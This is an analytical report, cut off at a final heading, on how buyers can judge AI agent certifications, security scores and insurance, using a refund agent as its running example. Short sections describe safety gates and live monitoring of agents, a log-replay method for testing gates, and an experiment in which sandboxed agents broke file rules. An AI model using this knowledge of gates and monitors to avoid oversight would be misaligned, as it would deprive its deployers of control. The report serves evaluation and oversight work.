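Certificates, scores and premiums depend partly on someone's assessment of the agent. Few buyers can repeat that assessment, so they have to consider who checks the assessors, what the assessors gain from a good result, and whether agents with good results later cause fewer losses.

### Who approves and chooses the assessors

ISO 42001 certificates come from firms approved by a separate accreditor, and the AICPA governs SOC 2. But AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Zeltser concludes that calling AIUC-1 a standard rests on AIUC's own authority, because no outside accreditor backs it.

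The two kinds of accreditation are easy to confuse because the same firms hold both. Schellman advertises that it was the first firm that ANAB, an American accreditation board, accredited for ISO 42001. That accreditation doesn't cover AIUC-1, for which AIUC accredits Schellman. Sensiba got ANAB's approval for ISO 42001 in May 2025 and later a provisional accreditation from AIUC. To get full accreditation, it had to complete a witness audit, in which the accreditor observes the firm at work on a real client. The audit is a useful check on the firm's competence, but AIUC sets the terms.

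Accounts also conflict on who tests the agent. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, says the auditor is responsible for the tests, but Schellman and Zeltser say AIUC runs them.

The vendor chooses its auditor. Sensiba lists itself, Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors. Zeltser warns that these firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The vendor also decides which of its products count as AI agents, because AIUC-1 does not define the term.

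| | AIUC-1 | AIRQ | RiskRubric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the method | AIUC | Adversa AI | Cloud Security Alliance, with help from some scanner firms |
| Who decides who may assess | AIUC | Adversa AI | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Who assesses the agent | AIUC tests it; an audit firm reviews evidence | AI programs, with human approval | Scanner firms |
| What a buyer can check | The requirements, and the audit report if the vendor shares it | The formula and public sources | The grade and the number of scanners behind it |

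AIRQ is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check, but it doesn't involve testing the agent. AIUC-1 involves the most direct examination, but much of the evidence is confidential.

### Whether someone else would get the same score

Anyone can recalculate an AIRQ score from an agent's component scores, and Adversa AI specifies when to round so that the results match. The component scores are harder to reproduce, because AI programs collect the evidence and assign the scores. Two AI reviewers, one taking an architect's perspective and the other an analyst's, then check each score against the evidence. Adversa AI says repeated runs on the same evidence give "extremely close" base scores, though not always identical ones. The reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the programs whose scores they check, particularly if they use the same model.

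Adversa AI describes the differences between raters as "bounded but real", without giving their size. If two raters gave an agent with an attack surface of 5.2 defence scores of 6 and 7, the first would place it among the Exposed Giants and the second among the Fortified Leaders. Adversa AI has a reviewer write a note on any agent within 0.3 of a group boundary. But defence scores are whole numbers, so on that scale the rule applies to an agent with exactly 7 points and not to one with 6.

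Adversa AI's ranking of sources is a bigger concern, because it places vendors' documentation and official vulnerability registries ahead of independent security labs. If two sources conflict, Adversa AI goes with the higher-ranked one and notes the discrepancy. If the refund agent's vendor wrote that nobody could bypass the agent's approval step, and an independent lab reported doing so, the vendor's account would prevail until the flaw appeared in a registry. A buyer should read the notes on such conflicts before relying on the score.

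For RiskRubric, Catteddu requires each scanner's scores to be stable "within reasonable bounds" when it retests the same system. How strict this is depends on the bounds and the number of tests. If attacks on the refund agent succeed 10% of the time, the success rate measured in repeated sets of 50 attacks would typically vary by about four percentage points, and in sets of 1,000 by about one. The alliance could publish how large a difference it tolerates.

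A stable score can still be wrong, since a scanner that never tries to obtain a false refund will miss that weakness every time. RiskRubric requires firms to keep their raw results, which is more useful here because an auditor can see which attacks a firm left out.

AIUC publishes no numerical pass mark, so nobody outside AIUC can reproduce its decision to certify an agent. A buyer with enough at stake could hire another tester and compare the findings with those in AIUC's report.

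### The credit-rating comparison

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser considers the incentives this creates the most important question about AIUC-1. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

AIUC has several conflicts of interest. It wrote the standard and benefits if many companies can meet it. It also tests agents that its own team helped prepare. If it refuses a certificate, it may lose a client and, because it also sells insurance, a potential policyholder.

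Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could try another, so a strict agency risked losing business.

The comparison fits AIUC-1's auditors better than its tests. A vendor can look for a lenient audit firm, but it can't take the tests elsewhere because only AIUC can issue an AIUC-1 certificate. Mindgard expects competing standards for agents, possibly from NIST or ISO. If they appear, AIUC would be under more pressure to please vendors.

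*Schellman CEO* (2026), an article by Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, discusses a White House accord that calls for outside assessments of AI developers. Desai argues that a firm's "objectivity deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls it evaluates. She also wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to face independent quality review. Her article concerns large AI developers, but her argument about objectivity also applies to AIUC when it helps a vendor repair its agent and then tests the repairs.

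Desai's own firm has an interest too, because it earns money from AIUC-1 audits. She calls AIUC's joint offering with the AICPA a promising step. Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor only, "not as a consultant or advisor", but its announcement of the partnership with AIUC lists "certification guidance" among its services. That may only mean explaining the process. A buyer can ask the vendor whether its auditor also advised it on how to pass.

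### Whether claims would punish lax testing

AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would lose money directly if the agents it certifies cause losses. In this it differs from the rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated. But AIUC works on commission and an outside insurer pays the claims, so the strength of its incentive to certify carefully depends on its contracts.

The earlier example of AIUC's commission left out the money AIUC earns from certification. Suppose AIUC earns $25,000 a year from certifying an agent, and the vendor buys a $1 million policy for $20,000. AIUC's commission is again an invented 15% of premiums and a fifth of the insurer's profit, and the insurer's policies make money overall. The insurer expects a 1% yearly chance of a full claim, but AIUC's tests missed a serious weakness and the true chance is 5%.

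| Expected result per year | AIUC | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Certification fee | +$25,000 | $0 |
| Premium, after splitting off the commission | +$3,000 | +$17,000 |
| Claims | $0 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on AIUC's share of profit | −$6,600 | +$6,600 |
| Total, before other costs | +$21,400 | −$26,400 |

AIUC makes money on an agent that loses the insurer money. With these figures, AIUC would lose by certifying the agent only if the yearly chance of a claim were above about 16%. The incentive also disappears if the vendor doesn't buy insurance, because AIUC keeps its fee and no claim can reduce its income. Mindgard describes insurance as a separate purchase that companies may make after certification.

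AIUC also has reason to be careful because the insurer could end the partnership if many certified agents caused claims, and a public failure could damage the reputation of every AIUC-1 certificate. These threats may matter more to AIUC than its share of profit, but they take effect slowly because claims can take a year or more to arrive, while AIUC receives the fee at once.

The founders are therefore right about the direction of the incentive but probably overstate its strength. AIUC could make their reply more convincing by publishing how much of its income depends on claims, or, better still, by having the insurer hire the testers.

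### Weil's case for insurers over hired auditors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that insurers should do the verification. He writes about the developers of the most advanced AI models, but much of his argument also applies to agents.

Several recent American proposals would have the government license private verifiers, which developers would then choose and pay. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire them. A Connecticut law allows the state to approve up to five verifiers in a pilot. Supporters of this model want the verifiers to answer to the government as well as to their clients. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a draft federal bill that would require a verifier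 to notify the US Attorney General if a system fell out of compliance or posed an imminent threat.

Weil expects verifiers to be lenient because a developer can choose whichever one is easiest to satisfy. The government could revoke the licences of lax verifiers, but to identify them it would need enough expertise to question their technical judgements. Proponents of private verification favour it largely because they think the government lacks that expertise.

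Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers assess the risks or hire firms to do so. The assessors would then work for an insurer that loses money on claims if they underestimate a risk and loses clients if they overestimate it. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires judging whether a model is safe.

Weil's main precedents come from electrical goods and cars. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, which needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. Auto insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars.

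That reasoning only partly applies to the refund agent. The retailer bears the cost of wrong refunds, so it has good reason to demand serious tests for refund errors. A data leak mainly harms the retailer's customers, who had no say in choosing the agent, so demand from buyers alone may produce too little testing for leaks.

Insurers have a financial reason to check for a risk only if they might have to pay for the resulting loss. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance likely won't work without liability. For example, if a vendor's contract caps its liability below the retention in its insurance policy, the insurer has no financial reason to check whether the agent leaks data.

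Weil concedes that for extreme catastrophes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the damage would far exceed what the insurer could pay. He would therefore add public oversight, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and make them liable for false ones.

Cyber insurance gives reason for doubt even about ordinary losses. CSIS says the market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the verification insurers needed to reduce risk, not just price it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may have saved the insurers money, but it made the next attack harder for the client to prevent.

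Trout is nevertheless more optimistic than critics such as Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. He points out that cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires. He also cites workers' compensation. After American laws made employers clearly liable for injuries, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though other changes in industry may have contributed to the decline. Trout works at AIUC but completed the research before joining.

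Trout also proposes a mutual, an insurer that AI companies would own together. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani makes a similar case in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which proposes a mutual that would review incidents and pool safety research. Members' own money would be at risk, so they would have a strong reason to stop each other from taking excessive risks. But they would be judging their own industry, so someone outside it would still need to check their work.

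### Scoring firms with security products to sell

Scoring firms have conflicts of interest too. Adversa AI sells AI security services, so it may gain business if companies are alarmed by its finding that only 11% of agents are both capable and well defended. The finding could still be correct, and readers can check part of it with the public formula.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) lists the security firms Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma as partners in the first version of RiskRubric. Tumeryk's chief executive helped write the method for the second version, and the company is both an official scanner and a seller of RiskRubric assessments, according to CIO Influence's *Tumeryk Partners with Cloud Security Alliance, Co-Authors Industry AI Risk Framework*.

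A firm that sells protection to worried buyers can gain from scores that are too low, while one that sells assessments to vendors may please them with scores that are too high. RiskRubric's disclosure rule covers a firm's own products and those of its affiliates, but the rules Catteddu lists don't mention customers. A buyer would also want to know if a scanner firm sold security software to the refund agent's vendor.

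Using several scanner firms helps if their interests differ. It helps much less if all of them hope to sell to the same vendors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. For about half of the plants, selected at random, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

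Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the ordinary system, presumably because false reports had become harder to get.

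The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements mattered most. The size of the effect may also be very different for audits of AI agents, because an auditor in Gujarat could help a client by writing down a lower number, whereas an AIUC-1 auditor has to submit evidence that AIUC then reviews.

Agent certification could use the same remedies. AIUC could assign audit firms to vendors at random and pay the firms from a common fund. It could also have an outside firm retest one certified agent in 20, without warning, and publish how often the results differed. The retests would be especially valuable because they would also check AIUC's own work.

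### Websites with a TRUSTe seal

A weak certificate can be worse than useless if the riskiest sellers are the most eager to get it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with other sites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites with a seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

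The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that carried it were slightly safer than average. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. The comparison does not show that TRUSTe's seal made any site worse.

Something similar could happen with agents. In the earlier example, 30% of refund agents were unreliable. Suppose 80% of their vendors apply for a certificate, but only 40% of the vendors of reliable agents do. Nearly all reliable agents pass, so the result depends on how many unreliable ones the tester catches:

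| Share of unreliable agents that pass | Share of certified agents that are unreliable |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 100% | 46% |

The first row uses the earlier rule of at most two failures in 500 tests. Under that rule, a certified agent is much less likely to be unreliable than the average agent, even though unreliable agents apply for certification twice as often as reliable ones. If a lenient tester passes 60% of the unreliable applicants, a certified agent is slightly more likely to be unreliable than one picked at random from the market.

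### Cyber-security ratings and insurance claims

Cyber-security ratings are probably the closest precedent for scoring agents. Firms such as Bitsight rate a company's security from the outside, for example by checking how quickly it installs updates. In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's data on about 365,000 organisations with its own records of cyber incidents and claims. It found that 14 of Bitsight's measures, including the overall rating, correlated with incidents.

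This suggests that a rating based on outside observation can help predict later losses. But Bitsight sells the ratings and Marsh McLennan sells cyber insurance, so both had a commercial interest in a positive result. A correlation also doesn't show that raising a rating prevents attacks, since a well-run company may have both good ratings and good defences that the ratings don't measure.

In 2023 Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to its own security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that used automated tools to keep their systems in secure configurations were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as those that did not. Requiring a second proof of identity at login worked well only when companies applied it to all their critical data and access points. This is a reason to check how much of an agent's activity a safeguard covers. If a check on the refund agent covered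 card payments but not store credit, that gap would be a clear weakness, even if the check worked perfectly on card payments.

### The missing study of agents

No published study seems to have compared AIUC-1, AIRQ or RiskRubric results with agents' later incidents. So nobody can say how much less often a certified agent causes losses, or whether an agent with an AIRQ score of 7 is safer than one with a 5.

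Adversa AI's "validation method" for its evidence penalty confirms only that a factor with a known vulnerability gets a higher number than a similar factor without one. It doesn't test whether the number predicts harm. This matters for insurers too, since they rely partly on tests while insurance claims are scarce.

A good study would start with agents' scores and certificates on a fixed date and follow each deployment for at least a year. It would include agents that failed certification and agents that never applied, because a study of certified agents alone couldn't show what difference a certificate makes. The researchers would define what counts as a loss before seeing any results, and people who didn't know the scores would classify the incidents.

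The researchers would have to count losses beyond those in insurance claims, which leave out small losses and those for which the vendor isn't liable. For refund agents, they could check a random sample of payments against order records. They would report losses per million conversations, since busy agents have more opportunities to fail. They would also need to test whether an assessor's score predicts losses better than simple facts such as how many records an agent can open.

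Such a study is feasible for routine errors. Suppose certified refund agents fail in 0.05% of conversations on average and uncertified ones in 0.1%, and the standard deviation of the failure rates in each group is about equal to the group's average. If the researchers measured each agent's rate accurately, they would need about 40 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

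Studying data leaks would require far more deployments. If the chance of a leak were 2.4% a year without a certificate and 1.2% with one, the researchers would need to follow about 1,900 deployments in each group for a year. Only a group of insurers or a large public registry of incidents could realistically provide that many. One faulty model could also cause leaks at many deployments at once, so the researchers might need several years of data.

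If certified agents had fewer losses, that would help a buyer choose, but it would not prove that certification had prevented losses, because careful vendors may be more likely to apply. To test whether certification itself reduces losses, AIUC could randomly decide which applicants go through repair and testing first. Outside researchers should then compare those applicants' losses with the losses of applicants still waiting, since AIUC would profit from a good result.

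Starting with AIRQ would take less work, because Adversa AI has already scored 100 agents. Researchers could count the serious vulnerabilities and incidents that become public after the scoring date. They would have to exclude earlier incidents, which already affect the scores, and adjust for the greater attention that popular agents attract. The result would show whether AIRQ predicts publicly reported security problems, but not whether it predicts ordinary refund errors, which rarely become public.

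## When the agent changes after it was assessed

A test result describes the agent as it was when tested. Vendors and buyers keep changing their agents afterward, but the badge or score stays the same until someone reassesses the agent. Even an unchanged agent can become riskier, because attackers find new methods.

### Changes that can make a result out of date

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter an AI system's risk, the effectiveness of a safeguard, the limits within which the organisation approved the system, or the conclusion of an earlier assessment. AIUC's list of examples is long. Most of it applies to the refund agent:

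| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model or its safety settings | The vendor moves to a new model version | Everything that depends on the agent's behaviour |
| Instructions or guardrails | The retailer rewrites its refund policy | Wrong refunds, especially in disputes |
| Data | Order records now include medical purchases | Data leaks, and what a leak would cost |
| Tools | The agent can now send email | Data leaks and prompt injection |
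| Permissions and limits | The refund limit rises | The new limit, and false claims for larger amounts |
| Memory | The agent remembers earlier conversations | Leaks between customers, and attacks spread over several conversations |
| Human oversight | Staff stop approving large refunds | How many wrong refunds get through |
| Users | The retailer opens in another country | Failure rates in the new mix of conversations |
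| Threats | Researchers publish a new attack | That attack, on the unchanged agent |

AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the organisation can show which parts the change doesn't affect. This is easy for some safeguards. For example, if the payment system enforces the refund limit outside the model, a new model can't exceed it. But a new model can affect every decision the agent makes within that limit, so the retailer would have to repeat the tests for wrong refunds.

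The list is advice to financial institutions, not a condition of AIUC-1. Under the standard, each company decides which changes need formal approval (E004) and tests those changes before release (C002). None of the 51 requirements calls for an extra outside test when a change occurs between the quarterly ones, although AIUC and a vendor could separately agree on changes that would require one.

### A higher refund limit with the same failure rate

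In the earlier example, the refund limit was $200 and a wrong refund cost $120. Suppose instead that the retailer starts with a limit of $100. The agent pays the first $100 of any larger claim, and staff check the rest. The agent makes a wrong refund in 0.1% of conversations, at an average cost of $70.

The retailer then raises the limit to $500. If the agent makes the same mistakes, its failure rate is still 0.1%. But it now pays the larger claims in full, so the average wrong refund might rise to $180 and the annual loss from $70,000 to $180,000. In the worst case, a trick that works 500 times before anyone notices could now cost up to $250,000 instead of $50,000.

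E004 gives a 10% shift in evaluation results as an example of a change that needs approval. This threshold would not catch a higher refund limit that leaves the failure rate unchanged. It can also be very loose. If the vendor measures the share of conversations without a wrong refund, a fall from 99.9% to 90% is a shift of less than 10%, but it means 100 times as many wrong refunds. E004 also mentions adding or removing guardrails, which may cover a higher limit if the company counts the limit as a guardrail. If the retailer sets the limit itself, the vendor may never hear of the change.

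After raising the limit, the retailer should confirm that the payment system blocks refunds above $500. Testers should also try to obtain false refunds of between $100 and $500, since larger payouts may attract more determined fraudsters. They should check how the agent handles honest customers with expensive orders too. Earlier tests of access to other customers' records do not need to be repeated if only the limit changed.

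### Refresh intervals and the pace of releases

| Assessment | Regular refresh | After a change in between |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Outside tests at least every three months, reassessment every year | The vendor tests the changes it has decided need approval |
| AIRQ | When Adversa AI rescores the agent | The old score describes the old version |
| RiskRubric | When scanner firms retest the agent | The old score describes the old version |
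| Insurance | Usually at renewal, often once a year | The policy may require notice of certain changes |

New models may appear much more often than quarterly tests. If a company released four models in seven weeks and kept up that pace, about seven would appear between two tests. A vendor doesn't have to adopt each one, and can often keep its agent on an older version for a while. A buyer may benefit more from a promise to do that, and to give notice before switching, than from a slightly shorter test interval.

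An undetected change can be expensive even with quarterly testing. If an update raised the refund agent's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5% the day after a test, the agent would make about 1,000 extra wrong refunds before the next test. At $120 each, they would cost $120,000, as much as the agent's wrong refunds normally cost in a year.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* combine the two approaches by calling for independent audits at least once a year, and also after significant changes or when new risks emerge. Insurance needs similar triggers. If a policy excludes untested versions, a model update could leave the retailer's $5 million leak uninsured until the next test. The buyer should ask which changes the vendor must report to its insurer, and whether cover continues while the insurer considers them.

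### Judging a change from old logs

Repeating every test after each change is slow, and trying the change on real customers exposes them to the risk. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, propose starting with logs of the agent's past runs. In their main case, a second AI model scores how risky each action looks, and a gate uses the score to allow the action, end the run, or refuse the action and let the agent try again. An organisation that wants a stricter gate replays each logged run up to the first point where the new gate would act differently. There are three possibilities:

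- The new gate never acts differently, so the logged outcome stands.
- The new gate ends the run. Harm before that point still counts, and the organisation states in advance how it will value what follows.
- The new gate refuses an action and the agent carries on. The log can't show what happens next, so a tester reruns the rest from a saved copy of the system, or calculates the best and worst cases.

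The harm rate after the change is the sum of the three parts:

P(harm) = P(harm, no difference) + P(harm, run ended) + P(harm, run continued differently)

This works only if nothing else changes and the agent doesn't learn of the new gate in advance. The log must also record when harm occurred, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a gate that ends the run would have ended it before the harm. In an experiment with 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues could show with 95% confidence that harm would occur in at most 6.4% of runs when the log included this timing, and in at most 15.9% when it did not.

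### What the experiments found

The largest experiment used an agent that does computer tasks by typing commands in an isolated test environment. Harm meant breaking a rule, for example by changing files outside the permitted folders. Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 runs with every action allowed, saved the system's state before actions that looked risky, and assessed two gates that refuse actions. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if they had 95% confidence that the harm rate was at most 25% and 95% confidence that the success rate was at least 37%.

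| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would act | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, with reruns and live | Reject | Approve |

For gate 2, the log contained 387 harmful runs in which the gate would never have acted and 23 in which it would have acted only at the last step. The reruns added 730 harmful runs, for a total of 1,140 out of 7,200, or 15.8%. The log alone was not enough to decide either case. Treating every refusal as the end of the run gave an estimated harm rate of 24.5% for gate 1. That estimate would have led to gate 1's approval, although the gate failed in live runs.

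The reruns took 15% of the agent calls needed for full live tests of both gates. Judged against the full live results, smaller live tests with about as many calls as the reruns got both decisions right only 56% of the time. Live tests with twice as many calls did so about 92% of the time. These call counts exclude creating the log. If the organisation has to create it first, the log and reruns together take more than twice as many calls as the larger of these live tests.

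Logs from the original model did not help in testing a new model, so the tester has to start again. Given the same inputs, the original model reproduced all 99 logged runs exactly, but only one when run at a different numerical precision. The new model reproduced none. This does not show that the new model is more dangerous, because a run can differ in wording and still end the same way.

The conditions at the start of a test also affect the result. One agent broke the rules in 11.5% of runs when it took over another agent's half-finished work, compared with 17.8% when it started the same tasks from scratch. If the refund agent takes over conversations from another agent, testers should include such handovers.

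The main weakness for the retailer is precision. Zhao and colleagues counted a prediction in the main experiment as a match if it was within 1.5 percentage points of the live result, which is 15 times the refund agent's failure rate. In all four comparisons that used reruns, live harm was also 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than predicted. The agents came from one model family and did not try to evade oversight. The experiment closest to refunds used an agent that changes airline bookings under written rules. The predicted and live harm rates were both 49.8%, but no retailer would deploy an agent that breaks its policy that often.

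### Applying the method to the refund limit

Raising the refund limit loosens a rule, so the old log leaves more uncertainty about the new failure rate than it would if the rule were tightened. Suppose the retailer has 100,000 logged conversations under the $100 limit. In 96,000 of them, the agent never tried to pay more than $100, so the new limit would make no difference. Seventy of these contain a wrong refund. In the other 4,000, the old limit reduced the payment. Thirty of those payments were wrong even after the reduction, but the log doesn't record what the customer and agent would have done after a full payment. The failure rate under the new limit could be anywhere from 0.1%, if only those 30 of the 4,000 failed, to 4.07%, if all of them did.

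The retailer could rerun a random sample of the 4,000 with simulated customers and a copy of the payment system. Zhao and colleagues derive a minimum for the average number of reruns needed:

reruns ≥ kl(1 − β, α) / kl(p, p + ζ/m − γ)

where kl(a, b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how easily a test can tell two rates apart. The other symbols are:

- α, the accepted chance of approving an unsafe change
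- β, the accepted chance of failing to approve a safe one
- p, the failure rate in the conversations that the log leaves open
- m, the share of all conversations that the log leaves open
- ζ, the gap between the true overall failure rate and the highest acceptable one
- γ, the possible error from reruns that differ from real conversations

Suppose the retailer accepts wrong refunds in at most 0.3% of conversations, and 3% of the open conversations would end in one. The overall rate is then 0.07% + 4% × 3% = 0.19%. With α at 5%, β at 10% and perfectly realistic reruns, the retailer needs at least about 284 reruns. A live test that ignored the log would need at least 10,200 conversations. But if γ could be 2.75 percentage points or more, no number of reruns would show whether the overall rate is within the 0.3% limit. Simulated customers could easily differ from real ones by that much.

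The calculation also treats the log's failure rate as exact and assumes that the agent doesn't know its limit. If the agent's instructions include the limit, changing it could change the agent's behaviour from the first message. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, telling the agent about a gate raised the share of runs that the gate ended from 38% to 45%, but the harm rate stayed the same. The retailer could avoid much of this problem by first testing the agent in isolation with a $500 limit enforced by the payment system, then using the log from that test to judge lower limits.

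### What live monitoring adds

Live monitoring covers the agent as it runs today, including changes that nobody reported. In addition to incidents, AIUC recommends recording near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, for example because a safeguard worked.

For the refund agent, a near miss is a wrong refund that the separate check blocks. In the original example, the check blocks about 77 wrong refunds a week and misses 19. The retailer can count every blocked refund, so a change shows up quickly. If an update made the agent attempt 50% more wrong refunds, the weekly count would rise to about 115, an increase far larger than its usual variation of about nine.

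A fall in near misses is harder to interpret. The agent may have improved, or the check may be missing more errors. If the check caught only two in five wrong refunds instead of four in five, near misses would halve to about 38 a week, while the number of wrong refunds getting through would triple to 58. A fall in human overrides, where staff reverse the agent's decision, is also hard to interpret, because staff override the agent less when they trust it too much. Planting a few known errors would show whether the check and the staff still catch them.

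Random checks of completed conversations help because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If the retailer compares 1,000 conversations a week with the order records, it should almost always detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 1% within a week. For a rise to 0.2%, it would need about nine weeks of checks to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, if it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

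AIUC also suggests recording what caused each incident, how long detection took and which safeguard limited the loss. The same record should include the version of the model, instructions and limits in force at the time. Otherwise the retailer may see that losses rose in March without knowing which of three updates to reverse.

### Harm that nobody reports

Complaints are a poor measure of harm. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2,000 refunds a year and 5% of those customers complain. The retailer would record 100 incidents. If the retailer then made complaining harder and the count fell to 50, the agent would appear safer even though it was doing just as much harm.

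Leaks can be even harder to find, since a stranger who receives someone else's address may say nothing. If the retailer discovers only half of its leaks, a 2.4% yearly chance of discovering one means the yearly chance of a leak is about 4.8%. The retailer could find some of the undiscovered leaks by comparing the customer in each conversation with the records the agent opened. This check would miss cases where the agent mistook a stranger for the customer at the start, because the name in the log would match the record.

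## How a buyer can combine the evidence

Suppose the retailer is about to buy the refund agent. The vendor has an AIUC-1 certificate, a good graded score, a test report showing 5 wrong refunds in 5,000 conversations, and a liability policy. The contract caps the vendor's liability to the retailer at $500,000. The retailer wants to know how much it will probably lose in a year and how much it could lose in a bad one.

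MLCommons (2025) asked researchers and companies what evaluations someone would need before launching an agent that can place an order or issue a refund. No single document yet answers that question, so the retailer has to take a different part of the risk estimate from each document it has.

### What each piece of evidence supports

The certificate is most useful for fixed limits. If it covers the version the retailer is buying, the retailer can be fairly confident that the agent cannot pay more than $200 in one payment, but not about how often it will pay $120 by mistake.

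The graded score can help the retailer choose between vendors. If two agents cost about the same, it makes sense to prefer one with much better documented defences. But no published study seems to have linked these scores to losses, so the retailer shouldn't reduce its loss estimate because of a good score.

Only the test report gives a failure rate. The earlier estimate was 1,000 wrong refunds a year, with an upper bound of 2,100, assuming the tests were independent and resembled the retailer's own traffic.

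A count of failures also leaves out what kind of failures they were. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) criticises single success rates because they don't show whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes to a task, fails predictably or keeps its errors small. The retailer should therefore read the five failed conversations. Five unrelated mistakes are a running cost, but if all five testers got money with the same false story, customers could too.

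The policy affects who pays for a leak and has no bearing on how likely one is.

Several good results can also come from the same source. For example, a certificate can raise an AIRQ score, and an insurer may rely on the certifier's tests. A retailer that treats these as independent evidence will be too confident.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves out | What to request |
|---|---|---|---|
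| Certificate | The agent met a list of requirements on a given date | How often it fails, and what has changed since | The scope, the audit report and the latest retest |
| Graded score | How the agent compares with others on the assessor's scale | Losses in money, and often the buyer's own settings | The component scores, their sources and the version scored |
| Test counts | A failure rate for the conversations tested | Rare disasters, new attacks and a different mix of customers | The raw counts, the failed conversations and the definition of a failure |
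| Policy | Who pays for certain losses, and up to what amount | How likely the losses are | The policy wording, the limit still available and the contract's liability cap |
| Premium | A rough ceiling on the payouts the insurer expects | Losses the policy does not cover | The price, the share meant for claims and the deployments covered |

### An average year and a bad year

To complete the estimate, the retailer needs a probability for the $5 million leak. Suppose it assumes 1% a year, instead of the 2.4% in earlier examples:

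expected loss = 1,000 × $120 + 1% × $5,000,000 = $170,000

The policy pays nothing for ordinary wrong refunds. If the vendor is liable for every leak and can pay its share, the retailer recovers $500,000 after each one:

expected recovery = 1% × $500,000 = $5,000

This leaves an expected annual loss of $165,000. In 99 years out of 100, the retailer loses about $120,000, all from ordinary errors. In a year with a leak, it also bears $4.5 million of the leak's cost, for a total of about $4.62 million. The vendor's liability reduces the retailer's expected loss by only 3% and its loss in a leak year by about 10%.

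### A leak probability that nobody has measured

The 1% is a guess, and 5,000 test conversations are far too few to check it. The retailer can instead see how much the result depends on the guess. After recovery, the expected loss is:

$120,000 + chance of a leak × $4,500,000

If the chance of a leak is 0.1%, the expected loss is $124,500. At 5% it is $345,000, and at 10% it is $570,000. The refund estimate is also uncertain, but within narrower limits. At its upper bound of 2,100 wrong refunds, the refund loss rises by $132,000, about as much as the expected loss would rise if the chance of a leak went from 1% to 3.9%.

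A premium can narrow the range a little. Suppose the vendor reveals that it pays $18,000 for a policy that covers only this deployment and would pay out $450,000 if the vendor were liable for a leak. An insurer that expects the premium to cover its claims must put the chance of a payout at 4% or less. If it expects the vendor to be liable for only half of all leaks, its estimate of the chance of a leak could be as high as 8%, and that estimate may be a guess.

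It is often easier to work out what probability of a leak would change the decision than to estimate the actual probability. Suppose the agent saves the retailer $400,000 a year in staff costs. With 1,000 wrong refunds a year, the agent costs more than it saves, on average, if the chance of a leak exceeds 6.2%. With 2,100, the break-even point is 3.3%. The retailer then only needs to know whether the chance could plausibly be above about 3%, not whether it is 0.5% or 1%. A chance above 3% is much harder to rule out if the agent can search the whole customer database.

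### Three ways to respond

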